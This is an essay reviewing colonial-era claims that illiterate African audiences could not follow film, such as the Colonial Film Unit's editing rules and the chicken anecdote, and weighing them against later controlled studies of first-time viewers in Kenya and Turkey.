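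The 1943 list is stranger still because its reasoning doesn't fit what the devices do. The bulletin's writer objected to pans and dolly shots as tricks that "short-circuit time and space", but a pan shows a continuous stretch of space in continuous time, much as a person sees it when turning their head. The fade, the only device the writer considered safe, often does mark a jump in time.

In 1944 the Colonial Office published a report on mass education in African societies, with Huxley on the committee and Sellers as a major adviser. The report lists "fading in" and "fading out" among the tricks that perplex less educated viewers, in a passage that Parsons attributes to Sellers's influence. Fades had been considered safe in 1943. People who had watched many audiences respond to them would hardly have changed their minds so quickly, so it seems likelier that no one had checked. Another passage,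 which follows Huxley, warns against laying "undue emphasis" on the "few experiments" made so far.

The bulletin states that "little study of the Africans' reactions to the cinema has been possible", but adds that the little there was had been enough to prove the need for a special technique. It cites careful observation at the earliest film shows, "certain experiments", and reports from officials that the films were achieving their purpose, and it promises questionnaires for a wider circle of observers. It does not report how many people watched, which films they saw or what they got wrong. Sellers's own article, *Production of Films for Primitive Peoples* (1941), drew on what a later bibliography calls experiments in Nigeria since 1929.

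Pearson's article suggests that some of the rules came from a general theory of learning rather than from watching film audiences in Africa. He reasons that all knowledge begins with sensation, above all sight, and that the mind moves from the known to the unknown, so a film must touch on something the viewer has already experienced. The theory is a respectable one, which the 1943 writer traced back to Socrates.

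A Sellers show was also not a good place to find out what people understood. He reported crowds of 2,000 to 15,000. A speaker explained the story before the film began and repeated its main message at the end. During the film, the commentator asked questions and the crowd shouted the answers. In *Machi Gaba*, a film about cleanliness, he said that a farmer was walking and working slowly and asked what was the matter with him. "He is sick," the audience replied. They could have worked that out from the commentary without watching the film. Rice observes that the Unit monitored and theorised about its films closely but paid far less attention to how audiences received them.

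Some later evidence counts against the rules. Diawara (1987), in *Sub-Saharan African film production*, quotes the critic J. Koyinde Vaughan, who wrote in 1957 that African audiences with a choice had overwhelmingly preferred commercial films to the Unit's simplified ones, despite their "complicated technical conventions". Vaughan was thinking of towns such as Accra, Lagos and Nairobi, where people could see films regularly. His remark suggests that people who kept going to the cinema soon didn't need the Unit's simplifications, though it doesn't show that a villager could follow a Hollywood film at the first attempt.

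### Two showings of *Hookworm*

By 1950 Norman Spurr had run a much better test in western Uganda, which he describes in *The Use of Disney's Hookworm Film with an African Audience*. Walt Disney's studio had made the film for country people in South America, and it broke most of the Unit's rules. A commentator tells a cartoon figure, Careless Charlie, why he is ill and how he can get well. An artist's brush enters the picture and draws Charlie's outline to remind viewers that he is only a drawing. His skin comes off to show hookworms in his intestine. Later a spade appears in the sky and digs a latrine in one whirl. When Charlie trips over a stone, the grass he is carrying wraps itself round the frame of the hut.

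Spurr first showed the film to welfare officers and demonstration teams, most of them Africans, at a conference in Kampala. They liked it but thought it would confuse a rural audience. An African doctor who ran a health centre thought people would understand it. "The obvious answer was to try it out," Spurr wrote, though others in this literature rarely considered doing so.

He chose two places where medical staff were about to treat people for hookworm, a fairly remote settlement called Igorora and a tin mine at Kafunzo. He had found that people struggled to listen and watch at once when the pictures were interesting, so he cut the commentary from about 870 words to 539, which came to 467 in Lunyankole, the local language. Before the film, a speaker reminded the audience of their own folk tales, in which animals talk and behave like human beings.

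Spurr then showed the film twice, first with its commentary. The second showing had none, so that people could talk freely while two observers wrote down what they heard. He chose not to question anyone because he expected to get only "the polite remark which the person concerned thought we wanted". (Latham's observers had asked such questions.) Spurr also hung a disc recorder's microphone over one group. The recording was mostly a jumble of voices, some in languages that the translator in Kampala didn't know well, but a few remarks could be made out.

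One viewer marvelled that "these intestinal creatures have teeth". Another was following Charlie, a cartoon figure who had to leave his tree and go for treatment: "He is going. No, he has postponed his journey, hopeless man!" This viewer understood what Charlie was meant to do and that he was putting it off. A third remark, that "this huge thing" was still baffling, is harder to interpret, because the speaker may have been puzzled by the worm's size or by what it was doing.

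Spurr concluded that people accepted the cartoon as long as it told its story in a fairly normal way or explained anything unusual. They accepted Charlie's missing skin, for example. His two observers thought the big close-up of the worm had caused no difficulty. Spurr believed it had confused some people, but he was sure they still knew what was happening, because they could see the worm's throat move as it sucked. This account of magnification, in which a clear action helped people follow the scene despite the puzzling size, is more believable than Pearson's account of the mosquito.

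When the film showed a latrine building itself, the audience put it down to European magic. Spurr took this as a sign that they approached the film literally, but it isn't obvious that he was right. Within the story, a spade that falls from the sky and digs by itself is magic, and a child in California might well have described it the same way. Spurr would have had to ask these viewers to know whether they thought Europeans could really build latrines like that.

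Spurr estimated that nearly everyone at Igorora turned up for treatment the next morning, but he wrote that it would be "foolish to conclude" that his film had caused the turnout. An intensive health campaign had ended there two or three weeks before the show, and a health officer had stayed on. Treatment numbers at the mine could not show the film's effect either, because staff stopped the workers as they came off shift and treated them "without very much choice". In Kenya, by contrast, the medical department made a hookworm film in 1926, and the film received part of the credit when 49,000 people had treatment over two years.

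Spurr also regretted that he couldn't tell how much viewers had known about hookworm beforehand, and wished he could show the film to people who had the disease but had never heard of it. He doubted that an African character and background would have made the film much clearer, though he limited that opinion to subjects like hookworm, whose symptoms and cure are the same everywhere. His evidence is thin, consisting of the observers' notes and a few lines recorded from one group, but he recognized which conclusions it couldn't support.

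### Eight months in Nigeria

Peter Morton-Williams worked in rural Nigeria from January to August 1952 and described the work in a 195-page report, *Cinema in Rural Nigeria* (1953). He first studied what people wanted and needed, then which films to show and what effect they had. He showed *Smallpox*, for instance, to Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Berom audiences. His team noted what people said and did during the films, and he also asked viewers about their reactions.

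Viewers seem to have followed the stories with little trouble. Igbo viewers clapped and cheered when Alabi, a smallpox patient, left hospital cured, so they had kept track of him through the film. A Berom man asked at the same scene why Alabi hadn't remembered God before. A viewer in an Igbo village said that many people there would have run away from the vaccinators too. He was comparing the film with life and evidently didn't confuse the two.

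*Amenu's Child* was unintentionally a harder test of editing, because the baby's death happens between two shots. The Yoruba viewers who found that cut startling must have understood what it meant, since it would not have startled them otherwise. But they may have learned of the death from the commentary rather than the cut, as Morton-Williams described the audience in the village of Soba as reacting "when they heard of the death of the child". If the commentator announced the death, their reaction is not good evidence that rural viewers could follow a jump in time without the visual link that the Unit thought essential.

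Yoruba audiences took in the film's story better than its lesson. They entirely overlooked a long stretch of advice on feeding children. Morton-Williams called the film "ineffectual" with them. He thought that customs of child care were too well established to change because a film asserted that one food was better than another. Following the story, noticing the advice and accepting it were thus separate outcomes in his fieldwork. An official who knew only that mothers were feeding their babies as before might have wrongly attributed this to the film's editing.

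According to a 1971 bibliography's summary of *Cinema in Rural Nigeria*, the aims were "more than achieved". This is hard to reconcile with that verdict on *Amenu's Child*, though the summary may refer to the shows as a whole.

The main weakness of Morton-Williams's evidence, which worried Spurr, is that viewers had some reason to be tactful with him because he worked for the Colonial Office. He had once seen most of a village flee into the bush when vaccinators arrived, and people that afraid of vaccination might not tell a government visitor what they really thought of a film about it. Their overheard remarks are safer evidence than their answers to his questions, and much of what he reports was overheard.

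### Kanye and the Copperbelt

The organisers at Kanye, in what is now Botswana, were trying to put on good film shows. Parsons called the shows an "experiment", borrowing the label from Notcutt's project. Hugh Ashton, a district commissioner with a doctorate in anthropology, ran them from 1944 to 1946 with a committee of African clerks and teachers, including Quett Masire, a future president of Botswana. They showed whatever they could get: British documentaries, newsreels, advertisements for tea, a series of Soviet war films and George Formby comedies. One programme of tea films in April 1945 drew 3,400 people.

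Ashton's reports give his own impressions, and since children were often in the majority, it isn't clear whose reactions he was describing. The reports are still refreshing because he was willing to blame the films. He thought most of the British ones would be "insipid" to "most audiences anywhere", and that people were tired of sermons. The only two commercial films, a second-rate Western and a weak American stage film, "were keenly followed and enjoyed". He believed that people had to learn to appreciate film gradually, and he wanted unfamiliar subjects treated simply and clearly. But he recommended teaching audiences through attractive programmes with some action.

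Audiences in Kanye also saw *The Two Brothers*, a South African Red Cross film in which one brother seeks treatment for syphilis from a traditional healer and the other from a Western doctor. The administrator Vernon Brelsford reported that reactions to the same film in Lusaka around 1945 ranged from bewilderment to the objection that it falsely suggested doctors could cure syphilis with the drugs shown. The viewers who objected had understood the film but didn't trust its maker. An average for "the African audience" would have hidden the difference between them and the viewers who were bewildered.

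In 1953 and 1954 the American anthropologist Hortense Powdermaker sent students to interview filmgoers on the Copperbelt, the mining region of Northern Rhodesia. Parsons calls this the only systematic research he knows of on colonial African audiences, though that seems unfair to Morton-Williams's work. People on the Copperbelt had been watching cowboy films since at least the 1930s, and they called staging "cheating" and actors "clowns". Yet Powdermaker reported that even better-educated men in their early twenties found it hard to accept that cowboy films were fiction, and thought the blows were heavy and the men really hurt.

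If Powdermaker was right, these viewers could follow films fluently long before they could reliably tell staged film from a record of events. The interviewers may have read too much into their answers, because someone who says that a cowboy got hurt may be talking about the story. Powdermaker thought American audiences were similar, since they criticised films about lives they knew but tended to accept what they saw of gangsters and the very rich.

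### What the experiments lacked

None of these projects had a proper comparison group. To test whether illiterate villagers needed scenes three times the usual length, a project would have had to show both lengths to similar villagers, and preferably to some English farm workers as well. Sellers compared his audiences with English schoolchildren, but he relied on his own idea of what those children could manage. Notcutt did learn something from comparing audiences in Kenya and Tanganyika, but he had not planned the comparison, and the audiences differed in too many ways for him to tell which difference mattered.

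Nobody established what each viewer had seen before, either. Huxley and Notcutt gave percentages only for whole crowds. If 5 to 10 per cent of a village audience of 840 had seen films, about 40 to 80 people could have explained things to their neighbours. They may also have talked the loudest, which would have made observers more likely to hear and record their remarks. Without knowing who was speaking, nobody could attribute a remark, clever or foolish, to a first-time viewer.

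The third gap is perhaps the most damaging because it directly affects the claims about editing. Viewers who had no difficulty with cuts could still fail to follow a film because of its language, the loudspeaker or the subject. Copperbelt audiences, for instance, found newsreels confusing. Parsons points out that the shots made sense only to viewers who knew enough English to follow the spoken commentary, whereas Sellers would have expected the string of quick shots itself to cause confusion.

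Spurr came closest to separating the pictures from the words when he showed *Hookworm* a second time in silence, but by then everyone had heard the commentary. If he had shown it silently first at one of his two sites, he would have learned how much people could understand from the pictures alone.

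## Controlled tests of people new to pictures and film

Psychologists later made some of the comparisons that the colonial film shows had lacked. They tested people one at a time and asked more experienced viewers the same questions. They began with still pictures.

### Still pictures

In 1962, Julian Hochberg and Virginia Brooks published a study of a single child. By the age of 19 months, the boy had seen pictures only in a few accidental glimpses, and nobody had ever told him what a picture showed. He had learned his words from real objects and toys. Hochberg and Brooks then showed him 21 drawings and photographs of familiar things, and he named nearly all of them.

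His success with the outline drawings is the telling part. An outline of a shoe has none of a shoe's colour or texture. If its meaning were a convention, as the meaning of the written word "shoe" is, he would have had no way to guess it. One child is enough to show that picture recognition doesn't require lessons. (He did have toys, though, and a toy car is already a likeness of something.)

Adults who have seen almost no pictures can be slower to recognise what one shows. Jan Deregowski and two colleagues tested the Me'en of Ethiopia in the early 1970s. Given a drawing on paper, some people felt and sniffed the paper and ignored the drawing. When the researchers switched to large pictures of animals on cloth, a more familiar material, most people recognised the animals, though some had to work them out part by part. *Audio Facilitates the Perception of Cinematic Continuity by First-time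 Viewers* mentions similar research in which people looked at the glossy surface of a photograph and needed only a brief prompt to look at the pattern on it instead.

It is harder to judge the distances between things in a picture than to name them. William Hudson published the best-known test of this in South Africa in 1960. In one of his drawings, a hunter aims a spear at an antelope. An elephant stands between them on the page, but it is drawn small, on a distant hill. Hudson asked people what they saw, what the man was doing and which animal was nearer to him. He scored "the antelope" as a three-dimensional answer, because it reflected depth cues such as relative size and overlapping outlines, and "the elephant" as a flat one.

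Black and white schoolchildren mostly gave three-dimensional answers, while unschooled labourers, including white ones, mostly gave flat answers. Hudson did not think schooling alone explained the difference, because some black adults with advanced education also gave flat answers. He thought people also needed informal practice with such pictures outside school.

Deregowski's follow-ups in Zambia in the late 1960s suggest that Hudson's test missed some people who could see depth. He gave people a drawing of a geometric figure and asked them to build it from sticks and balls of modelling clay. Many of those who had seemed to see no depth in Hudson's pictures built solid models. He also asked schoolchildren to copy a "trident" whose three prongs turn into two, which is puzzling only to someone who sees it as a solid object. Children who had built solid models looked at it for longer than at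 an ordinary trident before they could copy it, while those who had built flat models took about as long over both. So some of the difference between viewers was real, but its size depended on the task.

Critics objected that Hudson had tested schooling in one style of drawing. His pictures were sparse outlines, in which a small elephant on a line may be a distant elephant or a small one. His question about which animal was nearer the man was also ambiguous, because the elephant was nearer on the page but not in the imaginary scene. A labourer with no schooling had less reason than a pupil to assume that the question meant the scene. In 1974, Gustav Jahoda and Harry McGurk instead had Scottish and Ghanaian children place models on a board to show where the figures in a picture stood. Even young children in both countries responded to the depth.

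The critics are right that answering Hudson's question as if the picture were flat doesn't prove that someone cannot see depth in pictures. The trident results are harder for the critics to explain, because nobody asked the children an ambiguous question.

### A familiar story, cut and uncut

In a Kenyan study published in 1988, Renee Hobbs and three colleagues showed a film of a local story to adults who had never seen moving pictures. One version was a single continuous shot from a distance, and the other had cuts, zooms and close-ups. Viewers found the unedited version slightly easier, but they understood the two about equally well.

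This is evidence against the idea that cuts themselves confuse first-time viewers, but weaker evidence that the viewers understood them. Ildırar (2015), in *Film Okuryazarlığı* ("Film Literacy"), objects that the viewers may have pieced the events together from their knowledge of how such stories go. For example, someone who knows Cinderella can make sense of a shot of a ballroom followed by a shot of a shoe without help from the editing.

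### Fourteen clips in southern Turkey

Sermin Ildirar and Stephan Schwan, a psychologist in Tübingen, used short clips, many of which had no story to help viewers follow them. Ildirar took years to find suitable viewers. The 20 people in the study, published in 2010, were aged 40 to 80 and came from a part of the mountains that had long been without electricity, according to Birkbeck. The researchers compared them with two groups from the same region, one with moderate viewing experience and one with a lot. Each person watched 14 clips alone with the interviewer and described them.

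Some clips showed an everyday activity, such as making tea. Others contained one of seven kinds of visual break that are common in film. First-time viewers had trouble with four of these in particular:

- a cut from the outside of a building to the inside
- a cut from a wide view of a place to a closer view of part of it
- a cut from a person to what that person sees
- alternating shots of two people who face each other

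In the last case, two men looked in opposite directions in front of the same background. First-time viewers described one man disappearing and then another appearing.

First-time viewers coped well with clips that skipped a stretch of time or moved back and forth between two places, as long as the activity was familiar. (*Watching Movies for the First Time* lists skipped time among the failures, but Ildirar and her colleagues' later account lists it among the successes.) If viewers relied on a film's resemblance to natural sight, skipped time should have been harder to follow than a change from a distant view to a close one, because people often see a place from far off and then from close up, but they never skip ten minutes. *Watching Film for the First Time* concludes that viewers needed a familiar line of action. Someone who makes tea every day, for example, can fill in the steps that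 a clip of tea-making leaves out.

The Turkish viewers often failed to connect shots, but they knew that they were looking at pictures. They showed no sign of taking the film for reality. "Rather the contrary effect was observed," Schwan said in the Knowledge Media Research Center's *First-time film viewers give new insights how to comprehend film* (2010). This undermines the well-known stages of film literacy that Joan and Louis Forsdale proposed in 1966, largely from other people's accounts of film shows in places such as Uganda, Iran and Alaska. In the Forsdales' stages, viewers first fail to connect shots, then connect them but believe that what they see is real, and only later learn to interpret close-ups and pans.

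### What carries a viewer across a cut

Ildirar and Schwan (2015), in *First-time viewers' comprehension of films*, tested which kinds of link between shots help viewers understand film. They compared 20 first-time viewers with 20 who had a little viewing experience and 20 who had a lot. The shots in their clips shared an object, belonged to one chain of activity, or showed someone looking and then what that person was looking at.

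First-time viewers could use all three kinds of link. When a man held out a bucket in one shot and a woman took it in the next, they said he had given it to her. When a man looked up and a treetop followed, they said he was looking at the tree. But their understanding was "to a large degree fragile", and first showing two people together in a wide shot did not help viewers connect the separate shots of them that followed.

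In the first part of Ildirar and Ewing's 2018 test, viewers did not connect an expressionless man with a plate of soup. In the second part, the man licked his lips before the shot of the soup, looked sad before the gravestone and smiled before the little girl. All 20 experienced viewers connected the shots every time. First-time viewers still did not put the man in the same place as the thing that followed, and none said he looked hungry. When the gravestone followed, they said he was sorry for a loss, but that he was "here", looking at them, while the gravestone "was gone".

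The man looked straight into the camera throughout, as in the 1920s experiments that the clips imitated. This probably made the task harder, because viewers who thought he was looking at them would have had little reason to think he was looking at soup.

The instructions may also have mattered. The interviewer asked people to describe the clip as they had just described the view from their window, and people describing a view tend to list what is there. But experienced viewers received the same instruction and still connected the shots, so it can't explain the whole difference. The experienced viewers were also four or five years younger on average, but age can't explain the whole difference either, because the groups gave entirely different answers to the soup clip even though their ages overlapped almost completely.

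In the other 2018 study, 20 first-time viewers and 20 experienced ones watched 20 clips with sound. When two people said hello to each other in alternating shots, every first-time viewer understood that the two were face to face, even when the camera had crossed to their other side and both seemed to look the same way. Film-makers normally avoid crossing like this because they expect it to confuse people.

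No one saw the same clips without sound, so the evidence that sound helped comes from comparing these viewers with those in earlier studies who had failed with similar silent clips. The difference is large enough to make the conclusion plausible. The experienced group's 100 per cent scores are less informative than they seem, because the researchers used that group's answers to decide which interpretation counted as standard.

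### A house, then someone indoors

When first-time viewers watched silent shots such as a house followed by a woman indoors, they could describe the house, the woman and what she was doing, but most did not infer that the room was inside the house. One viewer who had just seen both shots could not say what the woman's house looked like.

Strictly speaking, that viewer was right, because nothing in the two pictures proves that they belong together. A film-maker could have shot them in different villages. An experienced viewer connects them because she assumes that somebody put the picture of the house there for a reason.

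Clips from the sound study show how much help a first-time viewer needs to make the connection:

| First shot | Second shot | Sound | First-time viewers who connected the shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| A village house | A woman sitting indoors | An unseen person calls "Sister Fatma!" in both shots | 100% |
| A village house | The inside of a house | Unseen dogs bark in both shots | 85% |
| A man chopping wood | A woman indoors by a fire | Chopping in both shots | 85% |
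| Hens outside a village house | Two women eating indoors | Clucking in both shots | 25% |
| An American house | A woman washing dishes | Running water, starting before the cut | 20% |

The call works so well because it gives the viewer a reason to connect the two places. If a woman indoors can hear someone outside shouting for Fatma, she must be nearby. One viewer placed the caller "outside, underneath the house" and added that the woman inside could hear but wasn't answering.

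Some first-time viewers connected the shots but pictured a different scene from experienced viewers. In the woodcutter sequence, only 15 per cent of first-time viewers said that the man was outside the house and the woman inside, compared with 90 per cent of experienced viewers. Another 40 per cent of first-time viewers understood that the wood and the fire belonged together but placed the man and woman next to each other.

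It isn't clear why barking helped so much more than clucking. There was only one clip of each kind, and 25 per cent is only five people, so the difference may be due to something incidental, such as how loud the hens were. It is clearer why the American clips failed. Some viewers took the single house, with its connected rooms and back porch, for several houses. Another clip showed a man whistling in a large university building with columns. One viewer decided that the building must be a mosque and was puzzled that anyone would whistle there. Nobody in the first-time group connected the inside of that building with the outside.

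### Natural sight or learned convention?

These results bear on a dispute, almost as old as film, over whether viewers must learn to understand it. In 1916 the psychologist Hugo Münsterberg compared the close-up to attention and the flashback to memory. The film theorist Joseph Anderson made a similar argument in 1996. People who see a tiger walk behind a bush expect it to come out on the other side, and he argued that they follow a movement across a cut in the same way. On this view, film needs no special literacy because its editing uses abilities people already have.

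Cuts may not be very strange to the eye. A researcher interviewed in Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Affects the Way We Perceive Movies* points out that people blink all the time, and that blinks interrupt vision somewhat as edits do. But a cut, unlike a blink, can move the viewer to a different room or a different year.

Hochberg and Brooks, whose earlier study showed that a child could name pictures without lessons, stressed in 1978 how much film differs from ordinary seeing. For example, a film can change the whole view instantly, and the viewer can't control when. *Enacting Media* goes further, arguing that viewers stop noticing edits only after they have formed a habit of watching film. It cites the Turkish studies but overstates them when it claims that first-time viewers don't see an object before and after a cut as the same object, since Ildirar and Schwan found that these viewers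 could do so.

A study of people making films, rather than watching them, suggests that the rules of editing are conventions. In work published in 1970, Sol Worth and John Adair taught six young Navajo adults to use a camera and join shots, without explaining Hollywood's rules. By Ildırar's account, none of the six had seen moving pictures before. They made 12 films and did not reinvent the rules. People sit in one shot and are walking in the next, without being shown getting up, and the film-makers saw no need for a smoother transition. However, Hollywood took ten or fifteen years to work out its rules, so six beginners could hardly have been expected to do so on a first attempt. Navajo viewers had trouble with the two films about unfamiliar subjects. All the films were silent, but one viewer said he couldn't understand those two because they were in a foreign language.

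Each side seems to be right about different editing conventions. First-time viewers can follow someone's gaze to an object, or an action to its result, across a cut. Both draw on habits that people form in infancy. But nothing in daily life prepares anyone to understand that a shot of a house shows where the next shot takes place. Ildırar thinks point-of-view shots are the hardest to understand, because nobody has ever seen through another person's eyes.

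First-time viewers may mainly have lacked the idea that somebody has arranged the shots to mean something. One of the sound clips shows a pond while something buzzes, then a close-up of a bee. Most people in both groups first took the buzzing for a motorbike. The experienced viewers corrected themselves when the bee appeared, as if they assumed the filmmaker had included it for a reason. First-time viewers often treated the motorbike and the bee as separate events.

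### How fast people learn

Nobody has followed a group of first-time viewers while they learned. The Turkish studies compared people with no viewing experience to neighbours who owned or had watched televisions, and the neighbours understood the clips. Learning therefore takes no more viewing than those neighbours had done, but it could take far less. *Watching Film for the First Time* refers to "extended prior experience" without giving a number of hours.

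The only evidence on repeated viewing comes from seven of the 20 inexperienced viewers in the sound study, who had already taken part in one of the earlier experiments. They gave the standard interpretation 84 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for the other 13. One session of short clips had evidently taught the seven little that lasted. They remembered seeing some pictures but none of the events shown. Still, most of the sound clips were so easy for everyone that there was little room to improve, and nobody had told the seven whether their earlier answers were right.

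For the same reason, viewers' failure to improve during a session doesn't show that learning is slow. The soup experiment had twelve main clips of eight seconds each, or about a minute and a half of film.

Ildirar and Schwan have suggested that the change could be sudden. If viewers are missing the idea of what a film is, explaining it might transform their understanding at once. A researcher could easily test this by explaining film to half of a group of first-time viewers, showing everyone the same silent clips and comparing the two halves. Ildirar and Ewing were still recommending such a study in 2018. I would guess that an explanation helps a good deal with the house and rather less with a shot through someone's eyes, but there is no data either way.

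Studies of children can't show how long it takes to learn to read film. In a 1985 experiment, children watched short silent films made with toys, then used the same toys to act out what had happened. Four-year-olds got 58 per cent right and seven-year-olds 84 per cent. The older children had both matured and watched more television, so either could explain the improvement. A 1990 study of 215 children found that their grasp of jumps in time depended more on how often they watched television than on their age. The four-year-olds in the 1985 experiment had the most trouble when the film cut back and forth between two places, getting only 37 per cent right, yet the Turkish adults new to film found this easy when they knew the activity.

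### Which colonial rules hold up

The best-supported colonial advice is Pearson's principle that a film should start from something its viewers know. Familiar actions and settings helped first-time viewers in several studies, and the two clips filmed in America were among the least understood.

The colonial worry about magnification also has some support. Some first-time viewers took the plate of soup for something as big as a well or a pool, and some described the bee as very large. This makes Pearson's story of the giant mosquito more believable than it looked on its own. It also counts against Sellers's preference for close shots over long ones, at least when the picture contains nothing to judge size by.

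These studies neither support nor refute Sellers's rule about slowness, because none of them varied shot length. Shots in the soup experiment averaged about four seconds, compared with the 10 to 13 seconds Ildırar gives for Hollywood films of Sellers's day. First-time viewers could still describe most of what these short shots showed, but they had difficulty connecting one shot to the next. Longer shots might have helped with that, though a longer shot of a house still wouldn't show who lives in it.

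Adding shots for continuity, as Sellers advised, would help only if they showed an action linking the other shots. The extra wide shot in the 2015 study did not help. *Watching Movies for the First Time* lists the banned pan shot among the devices in the 2010 clips, but not among those that viewers found especially hard. Fades, which the Colonial Film Unit considered safe, have not been tested with first-time viewers. Ildırar expects that a dissolve, in which one picture is gradually replaced by the next, would only give them more to work out.

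The evidence is weakest for illiteracy, the reason Sellers gave for his rules. Three of the 20 experienced viewers in the soup experiment could not read, but they connected the shots like everyone else in their group.

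## How much of the naive audience was administrators' prejudice

Sellers saw people fail to follow films and blamed their illiteracy. Other colonial officials reasoned in much the same way, taking something that had probably happened at a film show, such as laughter or a missed point, and blaming it on a defect they thought all illiterate Africans shared. Some of the observations were good, and the prejudice lay mostly in how officials explained them and in generalizing the explanation to all illiterate Africans.

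The table below covers eight of these claims. "Contradicted" means good evidence points the other way, and "unsupported" means nobody has offered good evidence for the claim.

| Claim about illiterate viewers | Evidence offered | Rival explanation | Controlled tests | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They can't make out a photograph | Sellers said they always turned it upside down | They had rarely handled one | People new to pictures recognise most of them, sometimes after a prompt | Contradicted |
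| They can't link scenes into a story | Sellers's impressions of early shows | Strange subjects, or a language they didn't know | First-time viewers miss some links but follow familiar actions | Partly supported |
| Pans and quick cuts confuse them | They thought the things in a pan were moving, and newsreels puzzled them | They couldn't follow the English commentary | Some cuts confuse, pans caused no special trouble, and nobody has tested speed | Partly supported |
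| Close-ups confuse them | The story of the giant mosquito | Somebody was joking | Some first-time viewers misjudge size or can't place a closer view | Partly supported |
| They give everything on the screen equal attention | About 30 viewers said they had seen a chicken | The chicken made the only sudden movement | None with first-time viewers | Unsupported |
| Their laughter shows cruelty or incomprehension | They laughed at wounded men and at a baby's death | Poor acting, foolish characters, a projector at the wrong speed | None, but some viewers gave their reasons | Contradicted |
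| They can't accept films about other peoples | People in Northern Rhodesia laughed at Nigerians | The clothes looked funny | Strange settings make shots harder to connect | Contradicted |
| Walking out shows incapacity | Men left a film about digging ridges | They didn't want to dig ridges | None | Unsupported |

### Where the officials had a point

Before Sellers made films, he gave health lessons with a magic lantern, a projector for still pictures, and decided that his audiences couldn't recognise what the pictures showed. To explain this, he said it was "well known" that an illiterate African who was handed a photograph of himself would "invariably" turn it upside down to focus his eyes on it (quoted by the historian James Burns and repeated in Schulze (2011), *AS Judd (1917) on African Sight*). Some people may have done so, but the Turkish first-time viewers kept photographs at home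 and could name what they saw on a screen, and so could a toddler who had hardly ever seen a picture.

Sellers was more accurate about moving pictures. He thought people understood them more easily than stills, but as "a collection of animated photographs a few of which they could appreciate", without linking the scenes into "any kind of story". Psychologists recorded something very similar in Turkey decades later, when people described a house and then a woman indoors without putting the woman in the house. "Any kind of story" is too strong, since the Turkish viewers could follow tea-making across a cut. Sellers had noticed a real difficulty that seems to affect people who haven't watched films, but he mistakenly treated it as a trait of illiterate Africans.

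John Wilson, of London University's African Institute, had used films to teach reading, and his recollections, published in 1961, also contain some good observations. The Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan made the recollections famous and quotes them at length in *Essential McLuhan*. Wilson said that when a man walked off the edge of the screen, viewers wanted to know what had happened to him. The film-makers began having the man turn a street corner, so that he disappeared in a way people were used to. The Turkish viewers said much the same about men who vanished at a cut.

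Wilson also said that pans confused people because they thought the things in the picture were moving. Things do slide across the screen during a pan, so these viewers had described what they saw correctly but didn't know that somebody had turned a camera. A pan could well be confusing the first time, but Wilson gave no numbers.

Viewers who saw a mosquito fill the screen said they were lucky that their own mosquitoes were so small. In *Selling soap and saving souls*, Worley reports the historian Megan Vaughan's point that Sellers and his successors never considered that this remark might have been ironic. Burns, whom Worley interviewed, thinks it very likely was, based on his own time in Zimbabwe. But the viewers may instead have misjudged the mosquito's size, given how some Turkish viewers interpreted the plate of soup.

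### "We saw a chicken"

The most famous story about African film audiences involves a chicken, and it has grown as people retold it. In Burns's version, several people at a show were keenly interested in a chicken that Sellers didn't remember filming. He watched the film again and saw the chicken running off, startled by one of the actors. He concluded that Africans "read" a screen from the bottom up, and that their eyes fix on anything that moves and ignore the rest. The second conclusion is hard to reconcile with the Colonial Film Unit's 1943 rule that such viewers looked at everything on the screen with equal interest.

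By 1950 the chicken story was so well known that Norman Spurr, in an article for *British Kinematography* that year, could describe the illiterate viewer simply as one who "still says, 'There is a chicken'".

Wilson told the story at more length in 1961. A sanitary inspector had made a five-minute film about getting rid of standing water, in which a labourer finds a tin, pours out the water, rubs it into the ground and puts the tin in a basket on a donkey. Wilson and his colleagues showed the film to an audience of "30-odd" and asked what they had seen. They said a chicken, and according to Wilson "this was all that had been seen." The staff went through the film frame by frame and found one crossing the bottom right-hand corner for about a second.

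Someone then asked Wilson whether the viewers had given any other answer. "No, this was the first quick response," he replied. When asked whether they had also seen a man, he said that they had, when the staff questioned them further. Wilson now said the interesting thing was that they "hadn't made a whole story" out of it.

The viewers mentioned the chicken first, but they had seen more than the chicken. They may well have missed the lesson about mosquitoes, but Wilson didn't explain how he knew, and "What did you see?" is a poor way to find out whether people have followed a story. No one asked thirty English villagers the same question for comparison. Wilson himself suggested that the chicken stood out because everything else in the film happened so slowly. This seems the best explanation available, and if it is right, the slow style meant to help viewers drew their attention to the chicken.

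It isn't certain which film they were watching. Schulze takes it to be one about hookworm, Wilson describes one about mosquitoes, and Burns says only that it was an early production. There may have been two incidents involving a chicken, but more probably people retold one anecdote for thirty years and the details changed.

McLuhan used the story in *The Gutenberg Galaxy* in 1962, under the heading "Why non-literate societies cannot see films or photos without much training", which Kuhns lists in *A dictionary of Marshall McLuhan's quotations*. He had come to the story through J. C. Carothers, a psychiatrist who held that rural Africans live largely in a world of sound. McLuhan printed Wilson's exchange with the questioner, including the "first quick response", but then ignored it. He was more interested in a theory that Wilson said he had heard from an artist and an eye specialist. According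 to this theory, an audience "accustomed to the film" focuses a little way in front of the screen and takes in the whole picture, while other people scan it piece by piece. Wilson was talking about practice with films, but McLuhan wrote that *literacy* gives people this power.

The theory is wrong anyway, because focusing in front of a screen only blurs it, and everybody scans. A researcher who tracks viewers' eyes writes on David Bordwell's website on cinema that people watching a film look mostly at faces and spend "virtually no time on peripheral details". The same page describes an experiment by Levin and Simons, who made a short film with nine deliberate changes between shots, such as a scarf that disappears and a plate that changes colour. Only one participant noticed anything, a vague sense that the actors' posture had changed. When the others knew to look for changes, they found two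 of the nine on average. Experienced viewers clearly don't take in the whole frame. Wilson's colleagues probably missed the chicken because they knew that the man and the tin mattered.

None of this shows where first-time viewers look, and there seem to be no recordings of their eye movements. But the story still circulates. In a version posted on the blog Teacher Tom (2024) in July 2024, the audience had scanned the images "segment by segment", "never making a story of it, while seeing the chicken".

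### What people laughed at

In 1943 the Colonial Film Unit sent 23 questions to officials from Ceylon to Zanzibar, most of them about how to make films. The Unit asked, for instance, which of seven camera devices, including pans and fades, the officials thought it could now use "with advantage". It also asked for examples of scenes that made people laugh.

Newell has collected reports of what made audiences laugh. People laughed when the wife in *Mr English at Home* kissed her husband goodbye and handed him his case, and when a little girl in the same film skipped and danced. They also laughed at a white man eating a meal and at Indian children eating out of bowls on the ground. Viewers who laughed at the kiss had understood that it was a kiss. The official who reported their laughter noted that such kisses were "quite foreign to natives", which is a sensible explanation.

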